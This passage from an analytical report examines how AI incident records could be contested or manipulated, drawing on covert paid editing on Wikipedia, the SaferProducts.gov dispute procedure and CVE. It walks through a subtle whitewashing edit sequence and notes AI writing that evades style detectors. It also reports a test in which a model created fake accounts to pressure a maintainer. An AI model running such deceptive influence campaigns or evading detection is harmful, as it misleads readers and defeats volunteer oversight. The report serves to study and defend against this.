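| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 | No duty to publish the reports |
| H.R. 9333 (US federal bill) | Not settled | Not settled | Introduced in June 2026 | Not settled |

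Article 73 comes closest to covering the harms common in the incident databases. The EU classes hiring software as high-risk, and a "serious incident" can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as well as a death or injury. If Larkfield sold its software in Europe and it unlawfully discriminated against the nurses, the company might have to report the discrimination. The EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

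The two American state laws would not cover Larkfield. California's law concerns events such as a death after the theft of a model, or an injury caused by a model its developer has lost control of. It does not cover an ordinary wrongful arrest or a discriminatory hiring system. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a researcher could not obtain them by request.

H.R. 9333 is potentially the broadest of the five. According to McGregor, it would define terms from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe" and create a path to federal incident reporting, beginning with voluntary steps. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it. McGregor expects a hard fight over its definitions and thresholds, and hopes the government will begin with security incidents, on which companies and officials already agree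 more.

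## Wikipedia: covert editing for pay

Companies that keep quiet about their failures may still try to change what other people write about them. Wikipedia has a long public record of such attempts because anyone can edit most of its pages and the site keeps past versions. It is also a more tempting target than any AI incident database. It had more than 3.5 billion visits in August 2026, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*.

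### How Wikipedia moderates open editing

Suppose Wikipedia has an article about Larkfield that mentions the rejected nurses in its opening paragraph. A Larkfield employee could delete the sentence about them, and on most pages readers would see the change immediately. At AIID the employee would have to persuade an editor first, whereas Wikipedia relies mainly on volunteers to notice and undo bad changes afterwards.

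| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page history | Anyone can see each past version and which account made each change | An account name need not identify a person |
| Reverting | Any editor can restore an earlier version | Somebody has to notice the change |
| Page protection | Administrators restrict who may edit a page | Most pages have no protection |
| Blocks | Administrators stop an account from editing | Its owner can open another |

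Administrators are experienced volunteers with extra powers. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) explains that they can impose further restrictions on "contentious topics", where disruptive editing is common. Free tools also make page histories easier to search. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* describes one that finds which account added a given passage.

Wikipedia expects each person to use one account but does not enforce this technically, according to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013). Editors call a deceptive extra account a "sockpuppet". An editor who suspects one presents evidence to an administrator. A few trusted users, known as checkusers, can also look up the IP addresses behind the accounts. If the administrator decides the accounts are sockpuppets, the accounts lose the right to edit and the case goes into a public archive.

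Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline discourages people from directly editing articles about themselves, their employers or their clients, and asks them to propose changes on the article's talk page, where editors discuss its content. Paid editing is not itself forbidden, but since June 2014 the terms of use have required paid editors to disclose their affiliation in the note attached to an edit, on their user page or on a talk page (Van Allen, 2014, *Wikipedia Now Requiring Full Disclosure of Paid Edits*). *Undisclosed paid editing* means changing an article for pay without this disclosure. A disclosure is easy to miss because none of these places is part of the article itself.

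### Wiki-PR: hundreds of accounts

The 2014 rule followed a scandal over Wiki-PR, an American company that sold Wikipedia articles. *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013), published in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, reports that the company charged about $500 for an article in 2011 and $2,000 or more by 2013. For another $99 a month, it would police other people's changes to the page. Wiki-PR sent thousands of unsolicited emails, one of which read, "Your competitors are getting on Wikipedia. Shouldn't you be on Wikipedia, too?"

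Most of the customers investigators identified were small companies, many of them in Silicon Valley, according to a Daily Dot passage in infoDOCKET's *Wikipedia extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013). The travel company Priceline was also a client. Much of the work was writing new promotional articles, many of which volunteers deleted because the subjects were too obscure to qualify for an article.

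Wiki-PR had about 25 staff, mostly in sales, and hired freelancers online to write. The freelancers worked from many locations, so checkusers could not trace them all to one office. They also varied their editing habits and often changed IP addresses. To avoid the volunteers who check new articles, they created pages in an area attached to their accounts and then moved them into the encyclopedia. Someone had warned about this gap in 2007, but honest editors used the same method, so using it was not suspicious in itself.

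Some of the sources were also misleading. CNN and Yahoo both ran sites where members of the public could publish their own stories. In at least one article, the editors labelled links to such stories as if they were CNN's and Yahoo's own journalism. Wiki-PR also planted articles on websites that accepted almost anything, then cited those articles. It used the same websites so often that investigators could find more of its work by searching for those sites.

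The investigation began in 2012 with an account called Morning277. By October 2013, volunteers had listed 323 confirmed accounts and 84 suspected ones. Simon Owens, a Daily Dot journalist, then emailed a few dozen companies whose articles came from these accounts. Four replied, on condition that he not name them, and said they had hired Wiki-PR. Volunteers could link the accounts through their edits, but it was the customers who confirmed that Wiki-PR was behind them.

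The file may also have mixed up two businesses. Palmer interviewed another paid editor, Wood, for the International Business Times, and Wood said that Morning277 was his. He admitted using several accounts, but complained that volunteers had assumed all his edits were paid and had deleted good articles he wrote for free. If he was right, some of the 323 accounts may have been unrelated to Wiki-PR, and the clean-up removed some honest work.

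Wikipedia's editors banned Wiki-PR, its staff and its contractors on 25 October 2013, after the company had been in business for more than two years. Some of its articles could therefore have lasted that long, although editors had deleted others soon enough for customers to complain. Administrators blocked more than 250 accounts. Wiki-PR's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal in October that the company's paid editors were "real people and not sockpuppets". This was a poor defence, because Wikipedia also forbids recruiting other people to push your position. In November, lawyers for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, ordered Wiki-PR to stop.

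Covert paid editing continued after the ban and the new terms of use. Wiki-PR's founders had started another firm, Status Labs, in 2012, and former employees later said it kept editing clients' pages. In 2015 volunteers found a separate ring of 381 accounts that had extorted money from businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected. Covert editing persisted partly because it can pay well and replacing a blocked account costs almost nothing. The Signpost calculated that 2,000 customers with one article each would have brought Wiki-PR $4 million.

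### Portland: a middleman and smaller changes

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British non-profit newsroom, published *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*. It reports that Portland Communications, a large London public relations firm, hired middlemen to make Wikipedia more flattering to its clients. Six former employees who had been involved in some of the work spoke to the reporters. Tim Allan, a former adviser to Tony Blair, founded Portland in 2001 and was the prime minister's communications chief when the story appeared.

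| On whose behalf | Alleged changes |
|---|---|
| Qatar | Put criticism below favourable material or added caveats to it; obscured a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen |
| AGRA, a farming programme in Africa with funding from the Gates Foundation | Removed evidence that it had failed to meet its aims |
| One of Libya's rival governments | Promoted it over the other |

The former employees said Qatar did not want readers to see the worst criticism straight away. Much of it concerned the deaths of migrant workers building stadiums for the 2022 World Cup.

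Portland had been caught editing Wikipedia before, so this time it allegedly used an outside contractor to hide its involvement. One former employee recalled, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." TBIJ said it had evidence of edits between 2016 and 2024. Web3 Consulting made many of those between 2016 and 2021, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, a summary of the Guardian's report. The Guardian noted that nobody had suggested Allan ordered the changes or knew about them, and that he had sold most of his shares.

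The reporters started with suspicious edits, according to The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its Green Revolution* (2026). But Portland's employees had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and TBIJ needed months to win their trust. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to TBIJ's questions. The edits are public, but the claim that Portland commissioned them relies heavily on anonymous sources.

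Editors restored AGRA's page after the story came out. If the last changes were made in 2024, some altered text must have lasted at least a year, and edits from 2016 could have lasted nearly ten. Allan resigned in February 2026, and Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* links the embarrassment to Portland, though the timing alone does not show why he left.

TBIJ complained in *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that Elon Musk was exploiting its investigation for his own purposes after an account on his platform, X, posted it with an attack. Musk has an interest in the matter because his company xAI launched a competitor to Wikipedia, Grokipedia, in 2025.

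### Why small edits last

Deleting the whole paragraph about the nurses would probably attract attention. A patient editor working for Larkfield could instead make four changes over several months:

1. Move the sentence from the opening paragraph to a section called "History".
2. Replace "found that the software had rejected forty qualified nurses" with "raised concerns about the software".
3. Swap the newspaper article for Larkfield's public statement as the source.
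4. Add a paragraph about an industry award above the sentence.

Each change has an innocent explanation, such as improving the order or replacing a source behind a paywall, and a volunteer who saw only one might well accept it. After all four changes, a reader who looked up Larkfield would be unlikely to learn what happened to the nurses, although nobody had inserted a false statement.

Small Wikipedia edits have more influence than their size suggests, according to Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), Fittarelli says these edits seem credible because people hardly notice them, and that their effects are hard to reverse once the information has spread.

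Covert editors sometimes make blunter changes when they need only a short-term effect. On 21 September 2026, an account called 4hgoat deleted text describing Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona, as a moderate. It was one of nine fake accounts that presented candidates in five closely fought districts as socialists, according to *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The findings appeared on 25 November, about three weeks after the election. The editors are not known to have been paid.

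#### Proving who paid

The Signpost (2020) examined edits about three current or former billionaires and concluded that page histories alone cannot prove an editor was paid, even if the editor claims to work for the billionaire. It still found strong evidence in at least two of the cases. Smallbones (2020) investigated Percepto, an Israeli reputation firm with twelve fake accounts, and thought it would probably have escaped notice if it hadn't made two minor editing mistakes.

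Private documents can provide better proof of paid editing, but few clients' messages become public. The Signpost (2026) quotes one in which Jeffrey Epstein objected to "a 10k fee per month" for a project that included changes to his Wikipedia article. Other editors later undid those changes.

Legitimate edits can also look suspicious. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) gives the example of an editor who removes a passage about a major controversy. The page history might show that later editors restored it, or the person who first added it might have been banned from the topic. An analyst who counted only deletions would mistake routine enforcement for whitewashing.

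Companies are not the only ones who break Wikipedia's rules. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) describes a fight over a mining company's article. An activist started it by adding controversial claims without references. People who appeared to be connected to the company then broke the rules on conflicts of interest, shared accounts and paid editing. The activist later removed some of the original changes and wrote in a more neutral tone, but both sides had broken the rules repeatedly.

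There seems to be no well-documented case of a company paying for covert edits about harm done by its AI systems. The nearest precedent among today's large AI companies is Microsoft's 2007 offer to pay a software engineer to edit articles about competing technical standards. As with AIID, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, since it took insiders to expose Portland.

### What detection studies can measure

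In *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* (2020), Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues describe a program they built to recognise paid work. According to Bayer's *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020* (2020), the team began with 1,006 accounts that past investigations had linked to undisclosed paid editing and added 98 they identified by hand. For comparison, they used articles from March 2019 by people with fewer than 200 edits who did not appear to be paid.

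The program examined the articles and the editing patterns of the accounts that created them. One of its best clues was the share of an account's edits that changed fewer than ten bytes, or roughly ten characters. Paid editors often make about ten trivial edits to earn extra editing rights before they create a promotional article.

Given one paid and one unpaid article, the program would rank the paid one as more suspicious about 98% of the time (an AUROC of 0.983). But a volunteer who had compiled the data commented under Bayer's article that the program flagged half of the new articles it was shown, "so clearly not much help in practice". The volunteer had not checked the final version, which might have been better.

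Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when paid articles are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new articles are paid work, and a program catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. It would flag 67 articles, 49 of them wrongly. Volunteers would still save time by checking 67 articles instead of 1,000, but they could not safely delete an article just because the program flagged it.

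A newer program looks for fake accounts, paid or not. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, collected data from 23,610 investigations and used 13,549 of them. In each case, the program analyzed a group's most active account and then tried to identify edits by the group's other accounts. Its only inputs were article titles and the short notes with which editors describe their changes. Training on thousands of other cases helped it adapt to a new writer from a few examples.

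In 1,355 test cases, the program's precision was about 69% and its recall about 71%. Without the practice, the same program's precision was 60%. About a quarter of the edits had no note, so the program had little information about them.

The test was also easier than everyday use, because 34% of the edits came from fake accounts. Judging by its scores, the program wrongly flagged roughly one in six of the other edits. If only 5% of edits came from fake accounts, fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. Raszewski and De Kock say the program cannot replace human investigators. They also worry that it could expose people with a legitimate second account, such as those who edit political articles in countries where doing so is dangerous.

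*Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group studying extremism and disinformation, groups accounts whose edits have similar meanings. One group consisted of nine editors and four fake accounts. The fake accounts' edits all updated statistics, including army sizes, in an article on relations between Russia and Ukraine. Similar edits are a reason to investigate, but people who follow the same news may make the same change independently.

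All these studies take their examples of guilty accounts from investigations that succeeded, so a program trained on them may learn to recognise careless editors and miss careful ones. A volunteer who works on such cases wrote in response to Bayer that firms with wealthy clients probably know the investigators' methods and adapt to them. The volunteer still thought detectors would be useful, because most of the work comes from less sophisticated editors, and filtering those out would leave people more time for the rest.

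A program that looks for suspicious new articles would also miss a softened sentence in an old one. A list of detected edits can't show how many went undetected, but former employees of a firm like Portland could help estimate the share. If they identified 50 covert edits, and Wikipedia's volunteers had already reversed 10 of them as suspicious, the detection rate for those 50 edits would be 20%. One firm's edits would not be typical of all paid work, but they would include some that nobody had caught.

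### Who edits, and what they leave out

Some of Wikipedia's gaps arise without manipulation, because volunteers write about what interests them and what they can find sources for. Only about a fifth of the biographies in the English edition are of women. Bayer summarises a study of people with biographies in more than 25 languages. It found that five countries accounted for more than 62% of the coverage, after allowing for each biography's prominence within Wikipedia.

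A determined group can close a small gap in coverage. *Writing Women in Mathematics into Wikipedia* (2017) describes a page created in 2007 that listed every speaker in a lecture series for women mathematicians. Some names linked to articles that did not yet exist, so volunteers could see which ones were missing. By 2017 every speaker had an article.

A small share of users also does most of the work. According to older figures from the SPLC, an American civil rights organisation, Wikipedia had more than 32 million registered users, but only about 130,000, or 0.4%, had been active in the past month. A much smaller core guarded the pages against vandalism and bias. Users made more than 860,000 edits a day, too many for this core to examine each one closely.

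Open editing does not prevent a small group from taking control, either. *Wikipedia in Wartime* recounts how a few editors took over the Croatian edition, dismantled policies that supported neutrality and introduced far-right narratives and disinformation. Anyone could still submit an edit, but that did little to help because the people enforcing the rules were among those responsible.

Attention varies widely even in the English edition. Britta Gustafson, an active editor, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that many of the most popular articles are very informative, but that "second-tier" articles do not consistently get close attention. Larkfield's article would almost certainly be second-tier. A firm that sells hiring software to hospitals has few fans or critics who would check its page every week, so a small edit to it would probably last longer than the same edit to Google's article.

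### The case for open editing

Wikipedia is more accurate than its openness might suggest. Experts who reviewed 42 science articles for the journal *Nature* in 2005 found about four mistakes per article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopaedia Britannica. The comparison shows that amateurs can produce good articles without an editor approving each change, though it is old and few companies had money at stake in the topics. Volunteers and automated programs quickly reverse most obvious vandalism on busy pages.

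Controversial articles can also improve through argument. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* stresses that the site is meant to move towards neutrality over time, even if some individual edits aren't neutral. It cites research that found more diverse groups of editors had more constructive debates and wrote better articles. This process needs enough editors with different views, and a page about a small company may never attract them.

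Companies sometimes have good reasons to want changes. If Larkfield's article gave the wrong number of nurses, the company could request a correction on the talk page, declare its interest and provide a reliable source. An unpaid editor would then decide whether to make the change. This amounts to open submission within a system of open editing, and the request stays public even if the editor rejects it.

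Parts of the public relations industry support this approach. Britain's professional body for the industry published guidance in 2012 that warned against secret editing. Phil Gomes, an executive at the large firm Edelman, helped create a flowchart that shows companies how to work with volunteers and avoid editing articles directly. Openly paid editors can also be valuable contributors. For example, an employee of the US National Archives discloses the job on Wikipedia and edits on the institution's behalf.

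Some paid editors object to disclosure. Alex Konanykhin, who ran the firm WikiExperts, argued in 2013 that naming clients would expose them to unfair attacks from editors hostile to business. Wood's complaint suggests such hostility exists, and a slow or unfriendly response could tempt an honest company to edit in secret. But secrecy prevents readers from telling a fair correction from a sales pitch. Handling disclosed requests promptly and politely seems a better solution.

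### What cheap AI text and agents change

Wiki-PR had to recruit people to write its articles, and one of them reported earning $9 an hour. A language model can write the same articles for a few cents, in a different style for each account. It could also make hundreds of harmless edits before posting them, so that a new account would look like an established volunteer's.

Some editors were using AI to write articles by 2024. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) examined 45 new English articles that software had flagged as AI-written, and found promotional pages and eight articles that pushed a view on a divisive political topic. One user had changed the listed outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", argued with other editors about the change, and then used AI to create a new article about the conflict. Wikipedia later removed the flagged pages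 and banned the user for running fake accounts. The 45 articles are too few to show how common this was, and the software may have flagged some that people wrote.

Detection by style is becoming harder. Volunteers maintain a guide that lists dozens of words and habits typical of AI writing, but The Signpost (2026) noted in January that people can give the guide to a model and tell it to avoid everything it lists. Raszewski and De Kock also expect editors to use AI to disguise their style, but they did not test their program on such text.

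AI agents can also act without a person directing each step. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model created fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer. Wikipedia depends on volunteers to judge similar disputes, and ten accounts that seem to agree could make a lone editor back down.

Agents might also help the defenders, but the work is difficult for them. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests whether agents look beyond a plausible page before they judge it. In one task, an account connected to a drug company rewords an antitrust fine as a "negotiated agreement". The new wording looks reasonable, so an agent has to check who made the edit. In another, three accounts revise an article about a disaster in quick succession, a pattern that an agent would not see on any single page. In a third, an automatic moderator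 wrongly flags an accurate, well-sourced edit. Agents that failed this task would delete true information, perhaps on thousands of pages.

The study found that agents' performance fell most sharply on these Wikipedia tasks, where the page is coherent and the contrary evidence is elsewhere. Newer models may do better, but if they generate many more warnings, volunteers will still have to check them, much as software maintainers now have to sort through machine-written bug reports.

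Automation could also leave fewer witnesses. Owens confirmed Wiki-PR's role by asking its customers, and TBIJ relied on six former employees of Portland. A firm that used AI agents would still have customers, but it might need only one or two people who knew what the accounts were doing.

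## US consumer complaint databases: the company's right to contest

A company that openly seeks a correction on Wikipedia can only post a request and hope a volunteer acts on it. US law gives manufacturers much more say when someone reports a dangerous product. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods, opened SaferProducts.gov, a public database of such reports, in March 2011. The CPSC tells the manufacturer about a report before publishing it, considers any claim that the report is wrong, and publishes the company's response beside the report.

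Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to create SaferProducts.gov in 2008, after recalls of dangerous cribs and toys. An older provision, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, restricts what the Commission may publish about a named product. Before the database existed, this restriction kept most hazards hidden until a recall, according to Consumer Federation of America's *SaferProducts.gov* (2016), a review of the database's first five years. Reports from the public are now exempt from section 6(b), but it still covers hazards that companies report to the Commission. The database can therefore include consumers' reports about a product but omit much of what its manufacturer knows.

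### Who may report, and what

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* allows reports from consumers, government agencies, health professionals, child-care providers and public safety bodies. The detailed rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021) define these categories broadly. "Consumers" include a victim's friends and lawyers, and people who only saw someone use the product. A trade association can report as a public safety body if it has a public safety purpose. An interested party could therefore often qualify without lying about its identity.

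The Commission publishes a report only if the report describes the product and the harm, names the manufacturer, and gives at least an approximate date. Submitters must also state their category, give their name and postal address, confirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge, and consent to publication. A risk of injury counts as harm even if nobody was hurt, but a complaint about price or quality alone does not qualify.

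The public never sees the submitter's name, and the manufacturer sees it only if the submitter agrees in writing. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the submitter had agreed in 83% of the published reports. The submitter was the victim in 37% of those reports and a relative of the victim in another 24%. The Commission does not have to check that a report is true, and the site carries a notice that the Commission does not guarantee accuracy.

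### One report's timetable

Larkfield's hiring software is not a household product, so this example uses an invented company, Halden, that sells an oven that recognises food with a camera. One night an oven turns itself on, and its owner burns her hand. She files a complete report on Monday 1 March.

| Latest date | What the Commission does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 March | Sends the report to Halden | 5 business days, "to the extent practicable" |
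| Monday 22 March | Publishes the report | 10 business days after sending it |
| Monday 29 March | Publishes the report if Halden has claimed that it is inaccurate, or if it lacks a model or serial number | 5 more business days |

Halden may send a comment, for example to say that the owner had set a timer. The company has to vouch for the comment's accuracy and ask for it to be published. The comment then appears with the report or as soon as possible afterwards.

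If the report reveals a trade secret, Halden can ask the Commission to remove that passage. If the Commission has not decided by the publication date, it publishes the report without the passage. Halden may sue if the Commission rejects its request.

Halden can also claim that the report is "materially inaccurate", meaning false or misleading in a way that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the oven. The company must identify the exact words it disputes and supply evidence, and it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission agrees, it can correct the report, add information or leave the report out, but the rules favour correction where possible.

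A claim can delay publication by only a week. If the Commission is still undecided on 29 March, it has to publish the report anyway. If it later finds an error, it has seven business days to correct or remove the information.

Other parts of the procedure are less strict. The deadline for sending the report to Halden is not absolute, and if the owner named the wrong manufacturer, the ten days start only when the Commission has identified the right one. The Commission also leaves out any report whose submitter says in writing that it was materially inaccurate. Halden may use the owner's contact details only to verify her report, but it could break that rule by offering her a refund to write that the report was materially inaccurate, and the Commission would be unlikely to notice.

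### How often companies contest reports

In the first four months, companies made 223 claims of inaccuracy. The Commission accepted 149 in full and 18 in part, and rejected 43. Most of the acceptances seem justified, since 119 of the accepted claims concerned reports that named the wrong manufacturer. Another 14 concerned reports that described no danger, such as one about a garden tractor that kept stopping.

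Companies argued in only five of the accepted claims that the evidence did not show the product was the source of the problem. In one, a technician had traced a gas leak to a loose pipe leading to the stove rather than the stove itself. Such claims can be expensive to prove, because a manufacturer may have to obtain the product and have a laboratory test it. In 35 of the 43 rejections, the Commission decided that the company had not met the burden of proof.

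These outcomes date from 2011, but CPSC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives newer estimates of yearly volume: 10,078 reports, 2,584 company comments, 191 claims of inaccuracy and 10 requests for confidentiality. Companies dispute the accuracy of about 1.9% of all reports, compared with about 4% in 2011 (223 of 5,464). The share is higher among reports that companies see, because the Commission does not send them incomplete ones. Part of the fall may be due to more reports reaching the right company, since companies can now register their brand names with the Commission.

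### Company Doe

One manufacturer went to court to keep a report out of the database. In 2011 a local government agency reported that an infant had died because of the company's product. The manufacturer told the Commission that the report was confusing and contradictory. The Commission removed some passages and proposed several new versions, but they could not agree. The company then sued under the name "Company Doe" and asked a federal court in Maryland to seal the case. It argued that an open lawsuit would reveal the information it wanted to keep out of the database.

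Under the court's rules, the case stayed secret until the judge ruled on that request nine months later. By then he had decided the whole dispute in the company's favour. He found that the report was materially inaccurate and did not describe harm "relating to the use" of the product, and he permanently barred the Commission from publishing it.

The public version of the judge's ruling came out three months later. He had let the company propose the redactions and rejected the Commission's narrower version. Public Citizen's *Federal appeals court orders records in the “Company Doe” case unsealed* quotes a typical sentence: "the report does not indicate how [REDACTED] is connected to [REDACTED]."

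The Commission dropped its appeal in December 2012, but Public Citizen and two other consumer groups continued to challenge the secrecy and won in April 2014. The Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2014) reproduces the appeals court's opinion. The court held that sealing the case had violated the public's constitutional right of access to court records. It ruled that a company's fear for its reputation did not justify secrecy, and it found no credible evidence that openness would have harmed the company in this case. It also held that the judge should not have let the company use a false name or left the request for secrecy undecided for so long.

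The company identified itself in May 2014 as Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers. The trial court unsealed the entire record in June, according to Public Citizen. The ban on publishing the report remained in force because the consumer groups had challenged only the secrecy.

A court agreed with Ergobaby about the report, so the company had good reason to contest it. But nobody outside the case could judge that until the records were unsealed. If the appeals court had allowed the records to stay sealed, other manufacturers could have contested reports in secret too, and researchers would not have known what was missing from the database.

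The ruling leaves room for secrecy in some future cases. One of the three judges wrote separately that he would have seen the matter very differently if Ergobaby had presented expert evidence of serious economic harm. In *Looking to Litigate in Secret Fourth Circuit Creates Hurdles for Product Manufacturers*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Morrison & Foerster pointed out that a lawsuit draws attention to the report and that companies can post a comment instead. Most companies seem to have reached the same conclusion, since Ergobaby's was still the only such lawsuit when the consumer groups reviewed the database in 2016.

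### What the database leaves out

Requiring these details protects companies from anonymous smears, but it also keeps most reports from being published. By September 2016 the Commission had received 88,414 reports through all its channels and published about a third of them. Many of the others came from sources such as coroners and news articles and lacked information the law requires.

Even a well-known official database misses most harm. It published 16 reports of deaths involving all-terrain vehicles in just over five years, although the Commission documents hundreds of these deaths every year. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Joint Comments* (2026), nursery products alone send an estimated 70,000 or more children under five to emergency departments in a year, about seven times the number of reports the Commission receives about all products.

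CPSC's *Supporting Statement* puts yearly reports through the website at 7,607, up from 6,522 when the Commission last renewed its permission to collect them. The Commission asked for another renewal in March 2026. When CPSC (2026) announced in July that it was modernising its separate injury-tracking system, it was still directing the public to SaferProducts.gov. But the database's future is not guaranteed. The law requires it only if Congress funds it, and McGregor wrote in June that the Commission's authority over such data "remains contested".

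### Mass filing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders and other financial companies, has a public database that contained 622,006 complaints in 2016. That was about 21 times as many as SaferProducts.gov had, although both databases began in 2011.

A large total can still mislead. Credit-repair firms charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit records, so they have a motive to file complaints in bulk. If one firm filed 5,000 complaints against a credit bureau, each worded differently by a language model, the bureau's total would rise by 5,000 even if its service had not changed. The complaints could all be false, or the firm could have 5,000 customers with real errors in their records. Neither the total nor the wording would show which was true.

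A much smaller campaign could distort SaferProducts.gov. In 2016, 63% of the roughly 3,800 companies in the database had only one report, so ten invented reports would make a small manufacturer look far worse than most others. The Commission estimates that a report takes 12 minutes to submit online and that a claim of inaccuracy takes a company 165 minutes. At those rates, ten false reports would take two hours to file and more than 27 hours to contest. Each report would need a name and address, which should deter some people, but a campaign group with ten willing members could supply them.

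### Open replies and covert influence

A company with an honest grievance has less reason to act in secret if it can complain openly and expect a prompt decision. Editors can also direct any private approach to the official procedure. If the company keeps sending private emails after that, there is more reason to doubt its motives.

Manufacturers use the open route, sending the Commission between 13 and 14 comments for every claim of inaccuracy. AIID had found only five official company responses by March 2025. One likely reason for the difference is that the Commission sends each complete report to the manufacturer and publishes it soon afterwards. But the Commission can also order recalls, which gives manufacturers an extra reason to respond, one that companies named in AIID lack. The number of comments also doesn't show whether companies have applied less pressure in private.

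Wikipedia's experience suggests that letting companies contest records openly is not enough to prevent manipulation. Companies hired Wiki-PR even though they could already request corrections on talk pages. Portland's clients allegedly wanted readers to overlook criticism, which a public reply would have drawn attention to. A right of reply probably helps most when a record is wrong, and does little to stop a company that wants to hide accurate information.

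Readers can also see only part of the Commission's procedure. The Commission publishes Halden's comment but not Halden's claims of inaccuracy. If it accepted a claim and left out the whole report, readers would see no sign that the report had existed. In practice, the main protection against abuse is the Commission's demand for evidence.

#### Does contesting a report delay it?

Companies can gain little on SaferProducts.gov by using the right to contest as a stalling tactic. In 2011, the Commission published 145 contested reports on time. It had decided the claims on 133 of them within ten business days, and the extra week that Congress later allowed would have covered all but two of the rest. Companies also don't seem to file claims in bulk today. About 131 companies a year make claims, averaging 1.5 each.

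Manufacturers told GAO that ten business days were too few to investigate an accident, and that a false report could damage a company before the Commission had ruled on it. The concern about false reports is reasonable, because some people who see one will never see the correction.

Consumer groups still suspect delays. In February 2026 they asked the Commission to set a clear limit on how long publication can take. The Commission replied that it follows the deadlines in the law. Both sides could be right, because the firm deadlines start only when the Commission sends the report to the company. Consumer Reports has said it would be "very concerned" if the Commission were holding back many reports for longer than the law allows, but it did not claim that this was happening. Comparing the dates on which the Commission received, sent and published a sample of reports would show where any delay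 occurs.

Companies gain little from stalling, because the Commission must publish a report by a fixed date even if it hasn't settled the dispute. Ergobaby had to sue to keep a report about its product out of the database.

### A right to contest AI incident records

At SaferProducts.gov, the Commission rules on disagreements between the complainant and the company. An editor writes the title and description of an AIID record, so if Larkfield objected to the title of the record about the nurses, one of the two people deciding the objection would be the editor who wrote it. AIID would need somebody else to rule on serious disputes, such as a board member with no connection to the company or the people harmed.

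AIID could publish the record at once and notify Larkfield the same day, without waiting for the company to respond. A report to the Commission may be the first public account of an accident, but AIID mostly summarises articles that anyone can already read.

Claims of mistaken identity should get a quick decision. They made up 80% of the accepted claims in the Commission's early figures, and an editor can often settle them by rereading the sources. Disputes about cause, such as whether recruiters would have rejected the same nurses anyway, are much harder to settle. AIID could publish Larkfield's argument as a company response and leave its own description unchanged until outsiders can check the evidence.

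AIID should also publish every request for a change, along with the decision and the old wording. This would be more open than the Commission's procedure and would make it harder to get an entry changed unnoticed. Some companies would stay silent for fear that plaintiffs would quote their requests in court, so readers should not treat silence as an admission.

The nurses would need the same right to contest as Larkfield. Under the Commission's rules, anyone may challenge a company's comment as inaccurate. Without a similar rule, Larkfield could add a misleading response to the record, and the nurses would have to find a journalist to correct it.

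The work would be manageable but not trivial. The Commission estimates that its 191 yearly claims take half of one employee's time, or about five hours each. AIID has recently been adding about 590 incidents a year. If companies contested 2% to 10% of them, AIID would receive 12 to 59 claims a year, which would take roughly 60 to 300 hours. The higher figure is nearly eight weeks of full-time work, a lot for a database with two incident editors. A page limit would help. The Commission already recommends that companies wanting a fast decision submit no more than five pages, including attachments.

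## The CVE catalogue: companies that record their own flaws

Manufacturers often write the entries on their own flaws in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public catalogue of software flaws, whereas a government agency decides what SaferProducts.gov publishes about a manufacturer. CVE gives each flaw a number, such as CVE-2020-19909, so that security staff can be sure they mean the same one. According to Paeth and colleagues, CVE was one of the models for AIID.

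In CVE, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to read data, alter it or disable a system. A flaw can enter the catalogue before anyone has exploited it, so a CVE entry is closer to a hazard than to an AI incident.

### How a flaw gets a number

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs CVE with US government funding, but other organisations assign most of the numbers. Nearly 500 had the authority to issue them in January 2026, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by Tod Beardsley, a member of CVE's board. Many are software or hardware makers that number the flaws in their own products. Others include research groups, national response teams and companies that run reward schemes for finding flaws.

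Suppose that Larkfield has this authority, and a researcher discovers that any job applicant can read other applicants' files by changing a number in a web address. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out what happens next:

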